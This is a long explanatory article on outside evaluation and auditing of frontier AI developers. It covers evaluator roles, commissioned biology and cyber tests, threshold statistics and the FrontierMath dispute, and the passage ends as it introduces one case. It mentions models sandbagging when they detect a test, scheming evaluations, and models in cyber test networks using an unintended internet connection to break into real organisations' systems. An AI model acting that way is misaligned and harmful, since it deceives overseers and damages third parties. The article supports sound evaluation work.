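# Outside Evaluation of AI Developers, from Commissioned Tests to Independent Audits

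## What outside evaluators and auditors do

In outside evaluation, people who do not work for an AI developer test and review its advanced models and the safety practices around them. The developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The outsiders are usually called evaluators or assessors. Some are nonprofits, such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which mostly tests how well AI systems can act on their own, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks. Others are businesses, such as Faculty, which is part of the consulting firm Accenture, or government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Some are individual scientists whom a developer invites to try a model on problems from their own field.

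Developers also test their own models, which is one reason to involve outsiders. At an October 2024 workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, complained that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves" (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024). Developers have their own reason to use outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company owes the public an account of its safety decisions but cannot publish everything behind them, because some of the material would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive. An outsider can review that material and tell the public what it shows, though how much the public learns depends on what the outsider was allowed to see and write.

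### The basic terms

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave or how well its safeguards hold. Researchers typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse the responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A common example is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer system and find a hidden piece of text. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, says the tests that matter most for safety decisions usually concern help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, and the automation of AI research.

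Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. Without it, a low score could mean either that the model can't do the task or that the tester didn't draw out its ability. To find out whether a model could copy itself and survive on the internet unaided, METR's researchers looked for the prompts that worked best, gave the model useful tools and trained it further on parts of the job, such as searching through a large number of files, TIME reported in March 2024. If a model fails with all this help, it will probably fail without it, though this inference is weaker when testers put less effort into elicitation.

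Two complications often arise in testing. A model's safety training may make it refuse a question it could answer, so developers sometimes give evaluators a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request, including harmful ones. A model may also underperform on purpose when it detects a test, which is known as sandbagging. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving several organisations access to models' written reasoning, because some cases of sandbagging might be visible only there.

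A safety framework is a developer's published policy that sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards required at each. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, stricter rules apply once a model reaches "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone could download, it had to assess whether a malicious user could train the model further until it reached High capability.

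A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, including the model's safety test results. The one for gpt-oss, for instance, records which of the outside reviewers' recommendations OpenAI adopted and why it rejected the rest.

### Producing facts and judging evidence

Outside assessment includes two very different kinds of work, which Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research calls fact generation and evidence analysis in his notes on third-party risk assessment. A tester who runs a capture-the-flag test generates facts, such as how many tasks a model solved with a given set of tools. A reviewer who reads a company's risk report judges whether the evidence, including test results and what the company reports about its monitoring, supports the conclusion that the risk is low.

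Shlegeris's category of fact generation includes METR's and UK AISI's tests for dangerous capabilities, security penetration tests, and Apollo Research's tests for scheming, which means a model's covert pursuit of aims its developer did not intend. His category of evidence analysis includes METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk and public scorecards such as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. A few projects do both fact generation and evidence analysis.

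He doubts that one organisation should usually do both. A full risk analysis rests on a branching tree of evidence, and he suspects that outsiders should produce only a small part of that evidence during the period of greatest risk, with the company reporting the rest. Whoever judges the whole argument is then several steps removed from whoever made any single measurement. The two jobs also require different skills, and he sees little use in having the security testers work for the organisation that writes the overall assessment. He finds it odd that widely cited papers on AI auditing treat the two jobs as one.

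METR's practice suggests that combining evaluation and auditing has some value. For METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic provided internal documents, written answers and staff interviews. METR also had its own earlier measurements of the length of software task that several Claude models could complete. It had not made those measurements for the review, but they informed its view of what the models could do and gave it at least one number that Anthropic had not supplied. This gain is modest, and Shlegeris could accept it while keeping his view of how to divide most of the work.

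Tests and reviews also fail in different ways. An honest, careful test can still be uninformative because, as Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, it is "very difficult" to make results meaningful outside the settings in which researchers test the model. A review can reach the wrong conclusion even when every number the reviewer sees is correct, if the company did not share a fact that would have changed that conclusion.

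Shlegeris describes the dilemma a reviewer faces when a developer won't disclose something, such as how it secures its models. If the reviewer makes a best guess, a developer with worse than average security does better by staying silent. If the reviewer assumes the worst, silence no longer helps the developer, but readers can't take the rating at face value and the developer can dismiss it as ignorant. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard of AI companies, initially rated Google poorly on security because Google disclosed little about it, and some people at Google DeepMind thought the scorecard less credible as a result.

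A related problem arises when a reviewer's conclusion depends on private evidence that the published report does not state. Shlegeris calls this "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an insult. Anthropic wants more or less this service when it asks outsiders to see what it cannot publish. The service can be useful, but readers have to trust the reviewer's judgement, whereas with a plainly stated test result they need only trust that nobody lied about it.

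### Confirmation, robustness and supplementation

Outside work also differs in what the developer wants it for. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) names three functions: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. It gives the developers' own account, describing practices that the Forum's member firms use or have considered, and it holds that assessors should receive only the minimum information necessary.

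Confirmation means checking the developer's own assessment. The evaluator may rerun the developer's tests, examine whether they measure what they are meant to, or check each step of the reasoning from the results to the safety conclusion. Someone reviewing a capture-the-flag test, for example, would ask whether it measures real offensive ability or only skill at puzzles. Rerunning the test can be difficult because the evaluator may need a near-identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, and the model's answers vary from run to run even when all of these are available.

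The gpt-oss release shows when a developer might prefer to have outsiders review its tests rather than repeat them. To estimate the worst that a malicious user could do with the model, OpenAI itself trained it to have dangerous abilities, in large experiments that few organisations outside the major AI companies could have run. OpenAI therefore shared its methods and records of the test runs with outside assessors over several weeks and asked for recommendations, some of which changed the final procedure. The assessors could catch flaws in the design of the tests but were much less likely to catch mistakes in how OpenAI ran them. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that methodology reviews in general have this weakness.

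Evaluators check robustness by testing whether the safety conclusion holds under a different method. They use their own tasks and scoring, or attack the safeguards with the tricks a malicious user would try. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of autonomy on long tasks, deception, planning of laboratory work and offensive hacking. A conclusion deserves more confidence when separate groups reach it by different methods. The Forum adds that outside methods vary in quality and that few people have both the testing skill and the subject knowledge.

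In supplementation, outside specialists fill a gap in the developer's staff, either by designing a tailored assessment for the company's internal use or by helping with testing during busy periods. OpenAI did something close to this for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, when it had a panel of experts write biological scenarios and try them on a helpful-only model. The experts scored how much the model's guidance would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice.

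The Forum says that supplementation is less about evaluating safety claims than about adding expertise and capacity. A biologist who writes questions for a developer improves the developer's test, but the developer still decides what the test is for and what to do with the score. Confirmation is ambiguous because it covers both of the jobs Shlegeris describes. "Externally confirmed" in a system card could mean that an evaluator reran a test, which produces a fact, or that an evaluator read the safety argument, which involves judging facts other people produced.

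### How "audit" came to be used loosely

The Forum's paper sensibly leaves "broader AI auditing practices" out of its scope, because the word "auditing" has had a confusing history in AI. In the strict sense, an auditor verifies a company's claims or practices against a stated standard, using non-public information, and issues a conclusion that others can rely on. Early outside testing of frontier models used non-public information but largely lacked the other elements of an audit.

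METR did much of that early testing under the name ARC Evals. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, founded it in 2022 as a project of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and it became a separate organisation in December 2023. On its old homepage, ARC Evals said it was a partner of Anthropic and OpenAI in evaluating their systems and might one day certify companies that showed a commitment to safety. Its first public report, which it presented as a pilot study, was about what it called autonomous replication and adaptation, a model's capacity to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles.

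METR's tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in 2023 left some people with the impression that it was an auditor. Its statement *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, in circulation by May 2024, asked people not to regard it as having audited either model. METR described the tests as "informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or research collaborations" and did not count them as meaningful oversight. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements and had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally committed to letting the findings affect a release.

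METR also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. It quoted OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, which said that ARC had tried several early versions but could not train them further, and never had the version that OpenAI released. The released version could handle longer inputs and solve problems better, and weaknesses in such areas had partly limited the earlier ones. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to train the final model further itself and test it before anyone could reach a reliable judgement.

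The vocabulary for outside evaluation is not settled. *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, complains that people use red teaming, auditing, evaluation and impact assessment sometimes as synonyms and sometimes for dramatically different activities, and argues that this confusion hurts policymakers most. In September 2026 the heads of six technology companies signed a White House document pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted by NPR. The wording appears to allow either, though an evaluator may only run a test, while an auditor in the strict sense has to reach a verdict against a standard. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, predicts that AI auditors will act like financial accounting firms. That prediction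 is not evidence of how the tests of 2023 worked.

### Five arrangements compared

Since the labels are unreliable, it helps to ask who chose an outside assessment's question, who built the test, what the evaluator could see, who paid and who could stop publication. The answers vary even within one company. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and contract excerpts it published in 2025 require assessors to get its written approval before publishing. Some of Anthropic's evaluators also need its approval, while others can publish without it, subject to redactions (the removal of confidential passages), according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. SecureBio, which is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, needs approval, but METR, whose staff work inside Anthropic as embedded evaluators,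 does not.

Funding arrangements also vary. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its embedded work and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funds. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed risks inside four developers. By METR's account, the companies approved which non-public evidence could appear in the report but had no editorial control.

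The table gives the usual terms. Its last row describes a design more than a practice. It covers the framework of Brundage and colleagues, which would grade audits by AI Assurance Levels and which Shlegeris lists as a proposal.

| Arrangement | Who sets the question | Who builds the test | What access the evaluator gets | Who usually pays | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned test | The developer, to fill a gap in its own testing | The evaluator, to the developer's need | What the task requires: the developer's specifications, sometimes a model | The developer | The developer |
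| Evaluator-designed test | The evaluator, often within a risk area agreed with the developer | The evaluator | A released or early model, sometimes with fewer safeguards or with its written reasoning visible | The developer, through fees or free model use, unless the evaluator declines | The developer, by contract, for unreleased models; the evaluator has more freedom with public ones |
| External review | The developer's risk report, whose claims the reviewer examines | Usually nobody; the reviewer judges existing evidence | The report, internal documents, written answers, staff interviews | Varies; some nonprofits decline payment | Varies: some reviewers need approval, others face only redactions |
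| Embedded or company-wide assessment | The evaluator and the developer, by agreement | The evaluator, who also draws on the developer's internal data | Unreleased models, internal systems and staff, within agreed limits | The developer or the evaluator's own funders | Usually the evaluator, subject to redactions or to approval of confidential evidence |
| Audit against a standard | The standard | The auditor, who may also rerun the developer's tests | Non-public records sufficient to verify each claim | Unsettled for AI; in financial auditing, the audited company | The auditor issues the conclusion; the standard or a law would fix how much becomes public |

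## How an outside evaluator builds a test for a developer

In a commissioned test, the developer handles the first and last steps, and in between an outside evaluator writes the tasks and decides how to grade them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers who supplement their own testing this way most often want specialist knowledge. A biosecurity specialist may notice a possible misuse of a biological method that an AI researcher would miss, and someone with long experience of breaking into computer systems can judge whether a model's hacking skills would work in a real attack. Other specialists bring test methods from software security or high-risk industries. The developer gets this help without employing a permanent team in every field.

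Biology is the easiest case to follow because Anthropic has published scores from several such tests for successive models. SecureBio, the consulting firm Deloitte and the scientific contractor Signature Science built or helped build these tests. Guidance for outside evaluators from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, puts the objective and the choice of evaluation first, followed by the test protocol and elicitation experiments. The discussions that led to the finished tests were private, so they are much harder to examine than the tests themselves.

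### From a threat model to a set of tasks

The developer starts with a threat model, an account of who could do harm with an AI model and how. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches "CB-1" if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known kinds of weapon and use them with catastrophic results. It reaches "CB-2" if it can stand in for the experts whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing new weapons. Anthropic wrote these definitions and can change them. Its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on its updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Outside specialists can advise on the threat model, but they can't make the developer add a danger it has left out, and even a carefully built test is useless if it tests for the wrong danger.

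The specification then turns the threat model into tasks people can score. Making a dangerous virus takes many steps, and no single test covers them all, so the developer has to pick steps that matter and that a model can attempt on a computer. For CB-1, Anthropic tests three: planning how to acquire a pathogen, solving practical problems in a virology laboratory, and getting viral DNA past the checks that DNA synthesis companies run on their orders. All three tests measure what a model can write, but not whether a reader could then do the work in a laboratory. A test that covers only the easily tested steps can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is.

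The table gives the scores of two models. The Claude Opus 5 scores come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of July. Anthropic published the Claude Mythos 5.1 scores on September 1. Mythos 5.1 is the model the public knows as Claude Fable 5.1, but without safeguards. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that this newer model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across Anthropic's chemical and biological tests.

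| Test | Builders | What the model has to do | Score Anthropic treats as notable | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology (two tasks) | SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science, with Anthropic | Design the whole process of acquiring a pathogen | Above 0.80 | 0.802 and 0.872 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety | Answer multiple-choice questions on practical virology, some with images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.59 | 0.58, on an updated version |
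| DNA Synthesis Screening Evasion | SecureBio | Design DNA fragments that assemble into a virus and get past screening | All 10 pathogens on at least one method | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10, under a differently worded rule |

### Writing the questions and measuring the experts

The outsiders' knowledge matters most in writing the tasks. The VCT has 322 questions, focused on laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. SecureBio chose virology methods that have both harmless and harmful uses, and left out general molecular biology and openly hazardous material. Much of the knowledge tested is tacit, the sort people usually pick up from colleagues at the bench, so a model that has it might replace some of the help a novice would otherwise need. This is an inference, because the test measures only whether the model knows the answer. The test also covers only problems that experts can put into words and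 pictures.

It's harder to say who shaped the long-form tasks. Anthropic says it developed them "with" SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science, but it doesn't specify in its 2026 cards what each of the three contributed or how much its own staff wrote. Readers therefore can't tell how independent the tasks are of the company whose model they test.

A score of 58% means little without knowing how people do on the same questions. On the VCT, experts averaged 22.1% and Mythos 5.1 scored more than two and a half times that, but this doesn't make the model a better virologist than they are. SecureBio notes that experts often answer only some of a test's questions. In its results for World Class Bio, a test of very rare knowledge, the only expert who beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had answered just two questions. Whoever recruits the experts and sets their working conditions can change the baseline considerably.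 The lower the baseline, the stronger the model looks and the sooner its score raises concern.

Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, has a fuller baseline for one of two tests that Anthropic uses for CB-2. Participants receive RNA sequences with their measured scores, predict the scores of other sequences, and then design new sequences that should score highly. Dyno has given the task to 57 people since 2018, telling them to spend no more than two or three hours on it. A model gets two hours of tool use and eight attempts. Anthropic takes note when the model's average passes the 75th percentile of these people, and again when it passes the best of them. Mythos 5.1 passed the 75th percentile on both prediction and design. Dyno's other test, which is about whether altered virus shells will assemble, has no human baseline, and Anthropic compares the model with a simple use of ESM-2, an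 existing protein model.

### The grader

A long written plan needs a grader far more than a multiple-choice test does. Deloitte did this grading for Anthropic in an uplift trial, which compares people who have a model's help with people who don't. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. Outside grading removes the temptation for Anthropic's staff to skew judgments of which plans look dangerous, but whoever writes the rubric still decides what earns points.

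Automatic grading has caused more trouble. SecureBio's DNA test scores each design on five criteria. Two cover whether a company could synthesise the fragments and whether they would get past screening, and every model in Anthropic's comparison got full marks on both. The models differ on the other three, which measure how well the fragments would assemble into something that works. Anthropic found that the grader can reject approaches that might be valid and pass others that wouldn't produce a functioning virus. It has decided that the test is no longer informative and plans to drop it from future system cards. Its reason is good, but Anthropic is judging a test of its own model, and SecureBio keeps a screening-evasion task in ABC-Bench, its own set of tests for AI agents.

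Dyno's arrangement is better protected. Anthropic sends the model's RNA designs to Dyno, which grades them with the rubric it uses for people. In the virus-shell test, the model can submit its predictions to Dyno's system only once, so Anthropic can't adjust its method after seeing a disappointing or alarming score. Dyno hasn't published the sequences, so the model can't have learned the answers in training.

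### What a threshold can and can't show

Anthropic also decides which scores count as notable, and it can change how it words the threshold. In July, a model reached the "high concern" level on the DNA test if it evaded all screening methods for at least one pathogen. By September, it had to meet all five criteria for all 10 pathogens on all methods, which is far harder. Anthropic noted a change to the VCT in the same part of the September card but didn't explain this one. The new wording may only describe the old rule more accurately. Either way, the July result of 7 of 10 and the September result of 1 of 10 aren't comparable, so the drop isn't evidence that the newer model is worse at this.

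Even a fixed threshold can be hard to apply. Suppose, with invented figures, that a test has 100 tasks, the developer has set the threshold at 50%, and a model solves 45 of them. It looks as if the model is below the threshold. But the 100 tasks are only a sample of the many similar tasks that the experts could have written, and on another 100 the model might have solved 40, or 52. The standard error of a proportion is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.45 × 0.55/100), or about 0.05. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side, so it runs from about 35% to about 55%. Because 50% lies inside that range, the test can't show that the model is below the threshold. (It can't show that the model is above it either.)

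With 100 tasks, the whole interval would fall below 50% only if the model solved 40 or fewer. If it kept solving 45%, the test would need about 380 tasks for that, which means paying for nearly four times as much expert writing. Running the same 100 tasks ten times doesn't fix the problem, because it averages out random variation between runs but not the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. SecureBio reports a VCT score of 52.0% ± 0.3% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, from at least ten runs. With 322 questions, the choice of questions alone would give a 95% interval of about five points each way, so the ±0.3 presumably describes only the variation between runs.

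The developer also decides what an inconclusive result means. A result of 45 out of 100 triggers stronger safeguards if the rule requires them unless the test shows that the model is below the threshold, but not if the rule requires them only once the test shows that the model is above it. Anthropic took the more cautious approach in May 2025. Its *System card* for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes a set of biological tests after which the company couldn't rule out that the model would give the level of help that calls for its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, so the company released the model with those safeguards.

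The interval also does not account for weak elicitation, so the true figure could be well above 55%. The long-form virology scores need similar care in interpretation, because Opus 5 passed the 0.80 mark on one task by 0.002.

### Delivery and the developer's own runs

Once the builder hands over the test, the developer can run it whenever it likes. Anthropic says it ran most of the evaluations of Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in-house. The contract determines who may hold the questions and answers. This issue became contentious with FrontierMath, a mathematics test that Epoch AI built for OpenAI.

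The developer chooses which snapshot of the model to test (a copy from some point in its training), how much time and which tools the model gets, and how to treat refusals. The treatment of refusals alone can reverse a result. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of SecureBio's test on especially dangerous human pathogens, but it was one of only two models to beat GPT-5.5 on the few questions it answered. Opus 4 therefore appears to know little if refusals count as wrong answers, but looks like one of the best models if they don't count at all. Partial refusals complicate scoring further. SecureBio found that when GPT-5.5 declined to help with screening evasion, it typically still submitted a partly correct answer.

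Anthropic handles refusals by also testing a helpful-only snapshot. In July it made the cautious choice to report the highest score from any snapshot on each test. The September card's summary of findings says all the evaluations used the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1, but its detailed biology section says several of the CB-1 scores come from an earlier, helpful-only snapshot. Someone who read only the summary would attribute those scores to the wrong snapshot.

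Changes to a test's code can also affect scores. Between July and September Anthropic updated its version of the VCT so that newer models could use their thinking and effort settings. In the old version Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56, which Anthropic described in July as an improvement. In the updated version Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic doesn't regard these differences as meaningful for CB-1, and that seems right, since all four scores are far above the experts' average. But the reversal shows that a ranking of two similar models isn't reliable. For the same reason, Anthropic's 0.58 for Mythos 5.1 can't be compared directly with SecureBio's 52% for GPT-5.5.

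### From the score to the release decision

The outside-built tests have had little effect on decisions in 2026. Mythos 5.1 passed the notable score on both long-form tasks and on the VCT, and Anthropic concluded that the model "may cross" the CB-1 threshold. But the company was already treating earlier, weaker models as having CB-1 capabilities and had the matching safeguards in place, so a somewhat lower score would probably have changed nothing. Anthropic's framework also relied less on simple pass marks by then. According to *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, an online summary of one of the company's system cards, a February 2026 revision put less emphasis on ruling a capability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk.

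The question is still open for CB-2, where Anthropic relied mainly on other evidence. Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on the automated tests, but Anthropic judged it the weaker model, partly because of its own small experiment. It had each model plan a 24-hour, $10,000 campaign to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early snapshot of Opus 5 produced 17 unranked designs in one try and none in another, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work.

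This is a plausible reason to distrust short tests, but the evidence is a comparison of one run of one model with two runs of another. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the result fit poorly with the safeguards. Opus 5 looked marginally better than Mythos 5 at virology, yet had lighter biological filters than Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. He asked why Fable 5 needs the stricter filters if Opus 5 doesn't.

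For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic put more weight on experts who worked with the model directly. They rated its help on a scale from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches, to 4, for insight comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2, and Anthropic says no expert has yet rated any model at the level of a world-leading expert. The experts found that the model rarely produced new ideas and gave overly optimistic plans until challenged. Anthropic concluded that the model isn't a CB-2 model, and it calls the automated tests "necessary but not sufficient" for that decision. When it released Mythos 5, Anthropic said the same judgement was much less clear than for its previous models, and that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

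Richer evidence can reasonably outweigh a test score, but the developer decides which evidence is richer, and the test builders have no say in that choice. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, an account of the model's February 2026 release, describes a chain from an internal evaluation team through an internal review team to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, with the chief executive making the final decision. Anthropic also decides which tests to keep. The 2025 Opus 4 card included results on bioweapons knowledge questions, creative biology and short computational biology tasks, none of which is among the automated tests for Opus 5.

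### Who should develop which test

In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, written mainly for governments, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues describe four ways to get a test built. First, a government AI institute can do everything itself. This gives independence, good security and access to classified information, but it is expensive and does nothing to help outside evaluators grow. Second, an institute can develop the test jointly with experts it hires, which adds specialist knowledge but requires more coordination. Third, a government or an AI company can fund an outsider who then works independently. This encourages experiment and lets several groups check each other, though the funder has less control over quality. Fourth, the AI company can build the test itself, which is cheap and draws on a lot of expertise but creates an obvious conflict of interest.

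Anthropic's commissioned tests fall somewhere between the last two. Outsiders supply the knowledge, but the company decides what tests it needs, receives them and often grades the results. The conflict of interest therefore remains, and commissioning adds a second, because an outsider who depends on repeat orders has a reason to please the company. In its review for Anthropic's risk report, SecureBio might have to judge conclusions that rest partly on its own tests, a conflict known as self-review.

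Thurnherr and colleagues count nine criteria for choosing among the four routes, although their main discussion has separate headings for only eight. Four concern the risk:

- how rare the necessary subject knowledge is
- whether the work requires sensitive or classified information
- how urgently anyone needs the test
- how well the builder's incentives match the public's interest in preventing the harm

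The others concern the method:

- how much access to the model the builder must have
- what the development costs
- how much technical skill the method takes
- whether a public body could verify that the test works

In their worked examples they also consider how uncertain the risk is and how standardised the method is.

The criteria for choosing who builds a test apply in two steps. The first step is to identify who can build it at all, which rules out anyone without the knowledge, clearance, money or model access. The second is to choose the most suitable of those candidates, based on who would be fastest or most efficient and who is independent enough given the size of the danger. If the best-placed builder's interests differ from the public's, the choice also depends on whether a public body would notice that the test didn't work, and how long that would take.

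The recommendations differ even within biology. A test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons may require classified information and deep access to the model, so Thurnherr and colleagues would have government bodies build it in-house. For an uplift study that uses only unclassified information, they would have governments fund several outsiders and perhaps also require AI companies to build tests that others can verify. The paper's fifteen authors include Seth Donoughe, who leads SecureBio's AI team, and a policy adviser at Apollo Research. Organisations like these could receive that funding, though that doesn't make the paper's reasoning wrong.

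The last question in the second step is the most useful one to ask about a commissioned test. The grader in SecureBio's DNA test could pass designs that wouldn't work, and the public knows this because Anthropic chose to publish it. Otherwise, an outsider with only the scores would have been unlikely to notice the flaw.

### When to commission a test

Commissioning is a good choice when the developer wants to improve its own knowledge and few people can write the questions. It also suits tests with hazardous content, which nobody should publish, and models won't have trained on an unpublished test. Classified material is harder to handle. The Forum says that outside help may be particularly valuable there, because developers may lack the data. Thurnherr and colleagues add that large-scale work with classified material is difficult in the private sector, and that private firms can't use the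 most sensitive of it at all. A developer that needs a test based on such material will probably have to get it from a government body. But Thurnherr and colleagues think that much of the work on biological tests needs no security clearance, such as testing how well a model helps with methods and troubleshooting.

Speed is the other strong argument for letting the developer run the test. Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model during training, and a team with the test on its own computers can repeat it for each one. An outsider who comes in before a release has much less time. SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for about a week, and it could draw few conclusions from the protein-design tasks because the model refused so many of them.

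The public gets a score the developer produced, on questions outsiders usually can't see, and a threshold the developer chose. SecureBio's name on the test is a reason to think the questions are good, but it isn't evidence that SecureBio watched the runs or agrees with the conclusion. If SecureBio disagrees, its contract may not allow it to say so.

A test result can go out of date. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes regular runs of BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts that measures which biological requests a model refuses. SecureBio started the runs because system cards only show how safeguards performed at launch. Over about a month, most models hardly changed, but one of Anthropic's went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%.

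## Who owns a commissioned test and who answers for its failures

Two disputes show how much the contract behind an outside-built test matters. In the first, contributors to the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and its readers learned late that OpenAI had paid for the problems and could see most of the answers. The second followed a series of cybersecurity tests in 2026, in which AI models broke into real organisations' systems from test environments an outside company had set up. The developers and the company gave different accounts of what had gone wrong.

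### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. According to Our World in Data, a model submits each answer as Python code and gets one point for a correct final answer and nothing otherwise. Only 12 of the problems are public. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, announced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming OpenAI as its funder.

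Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the terms of OpenAI's commission. OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned. It can see the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch may test any company's model and publish the results, so other developers are competing on a test that a rival owns. Epoch needs OpenAI's written permission to share questions or answers with anyone else.

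Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It asked before the November announcement but didn't get an answer until OpenAI was about to announce its o3 model in December. Epoch then updated its paper to mention the partnership, but didn't explain who owned the problems or who could read the solutions until January 2025, after a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, had drawn attention to the arrangement.

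Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems for Epoch didn't know that OpenAI was funding the work. Epoch says its contract did not stop it from telling them that the sponsor was an AI company. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch wrote that the contract limited what it could say, and that Epoch "should have made transparency with our contributors a non-negotiable part of our agreement", as quoted in *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025). Both statements can be true if Epoch could mention an AI company but not name it, and in that case it could still have told its contributors more than it did.

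OpenAI denied that FrontierMath data had guided the development of o1 or o3 at all. Besiroglu said Epoch had a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train models on the material. One commenter on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* told Epoch to get this in writing and offered an even bet that OpenAI would refuse. The advice was sound whatever OpenAI's intentions, because outsiders can't read a verbal agreement and it's easy to disagree later about what it covered. For example, a developer could fit its model to the test without training on the problems, by picking the version with the best FrontierMath score.

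### What a held-out set can detect

Held-out problems are those whose answers the developer doesn't receive. If a model has learned the visible answers during training, it should do much better on the visible problems than on the held-out ones, because a memorised answer to a FrontierMath problem earns the same point as one the model worked out. A gap could also mean that the held-out problems are harder. The evaluator can guard against this by choosing them at random and by running other companies' models on both sets. If every model scores lower on the held-out set, its problems are probably harder, but if only the owner's model does, the owner's access to the visible answers is a more likely explanation.

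A small held-out set can reveal only a large advantage from seeing the answers. Suppose OpenAI can see the answers to 250 problems but not to another 50, and a model's true success rate is 30% on both sets. The standard error of the difference between its two scores is √(0.3 × 0.7 × (1/250 + 1/50)), or about 0.07, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 14 percentage points in either direction. If access to the answers raised the model's score on the 250 problems by five points, the comparison would probably miss it.

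Other advantages leave no gap between the scores on the visible and held-out problems. OpenAI receives the text of the 50 held-out problems, so it could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them. It could also study the visible problems to learn which branches of mathematics appear most in the test, then write similar problems for training. This would raise both scores and overstate how well the model does at mathematics in general. Besiroglu called the held-out set "unseen", which was too strong because the developer would receive the questions. Epoch's official wording, that no AI developer would have the solutions, is more accurate.

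Epoch was also still preparing this safeguard, the held-out set, when OpenAI reported o3's score, the benchmark's most prominent early result. Epoch's project lead said he believed the score but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the held-out problems itself.

After the dispute, Epoch AI promised to tell all contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish the same information. The promise applied to a further set of harder problems that OpenAI had already commissioned, apparently the 50 that now form the benchmark's Tier 4. Public descriptions have also improved. Our World in Data tells readers of its FrontierMath scores that OpenAI funded the benchmark and that OpenAI's models are among those tested. These disclosures help people interpret a score, but they don't reduce the owner's advantage. After Epoch's statement,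 OpenAI still owned the problems and controlled who else could see them.

### Test environments that reached real organisations

Irregular, a Tel Aviv company formerly called Pattern Labs, runs cybersecurity tests for customers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. It builds simulated company networks and has models attempt capture-the-flag exercises inside them. In 2026 some of these networks had a working internet connection that the developers believed was closed, and in a small share of runs a model used it to gain access to a real organisation's systems.

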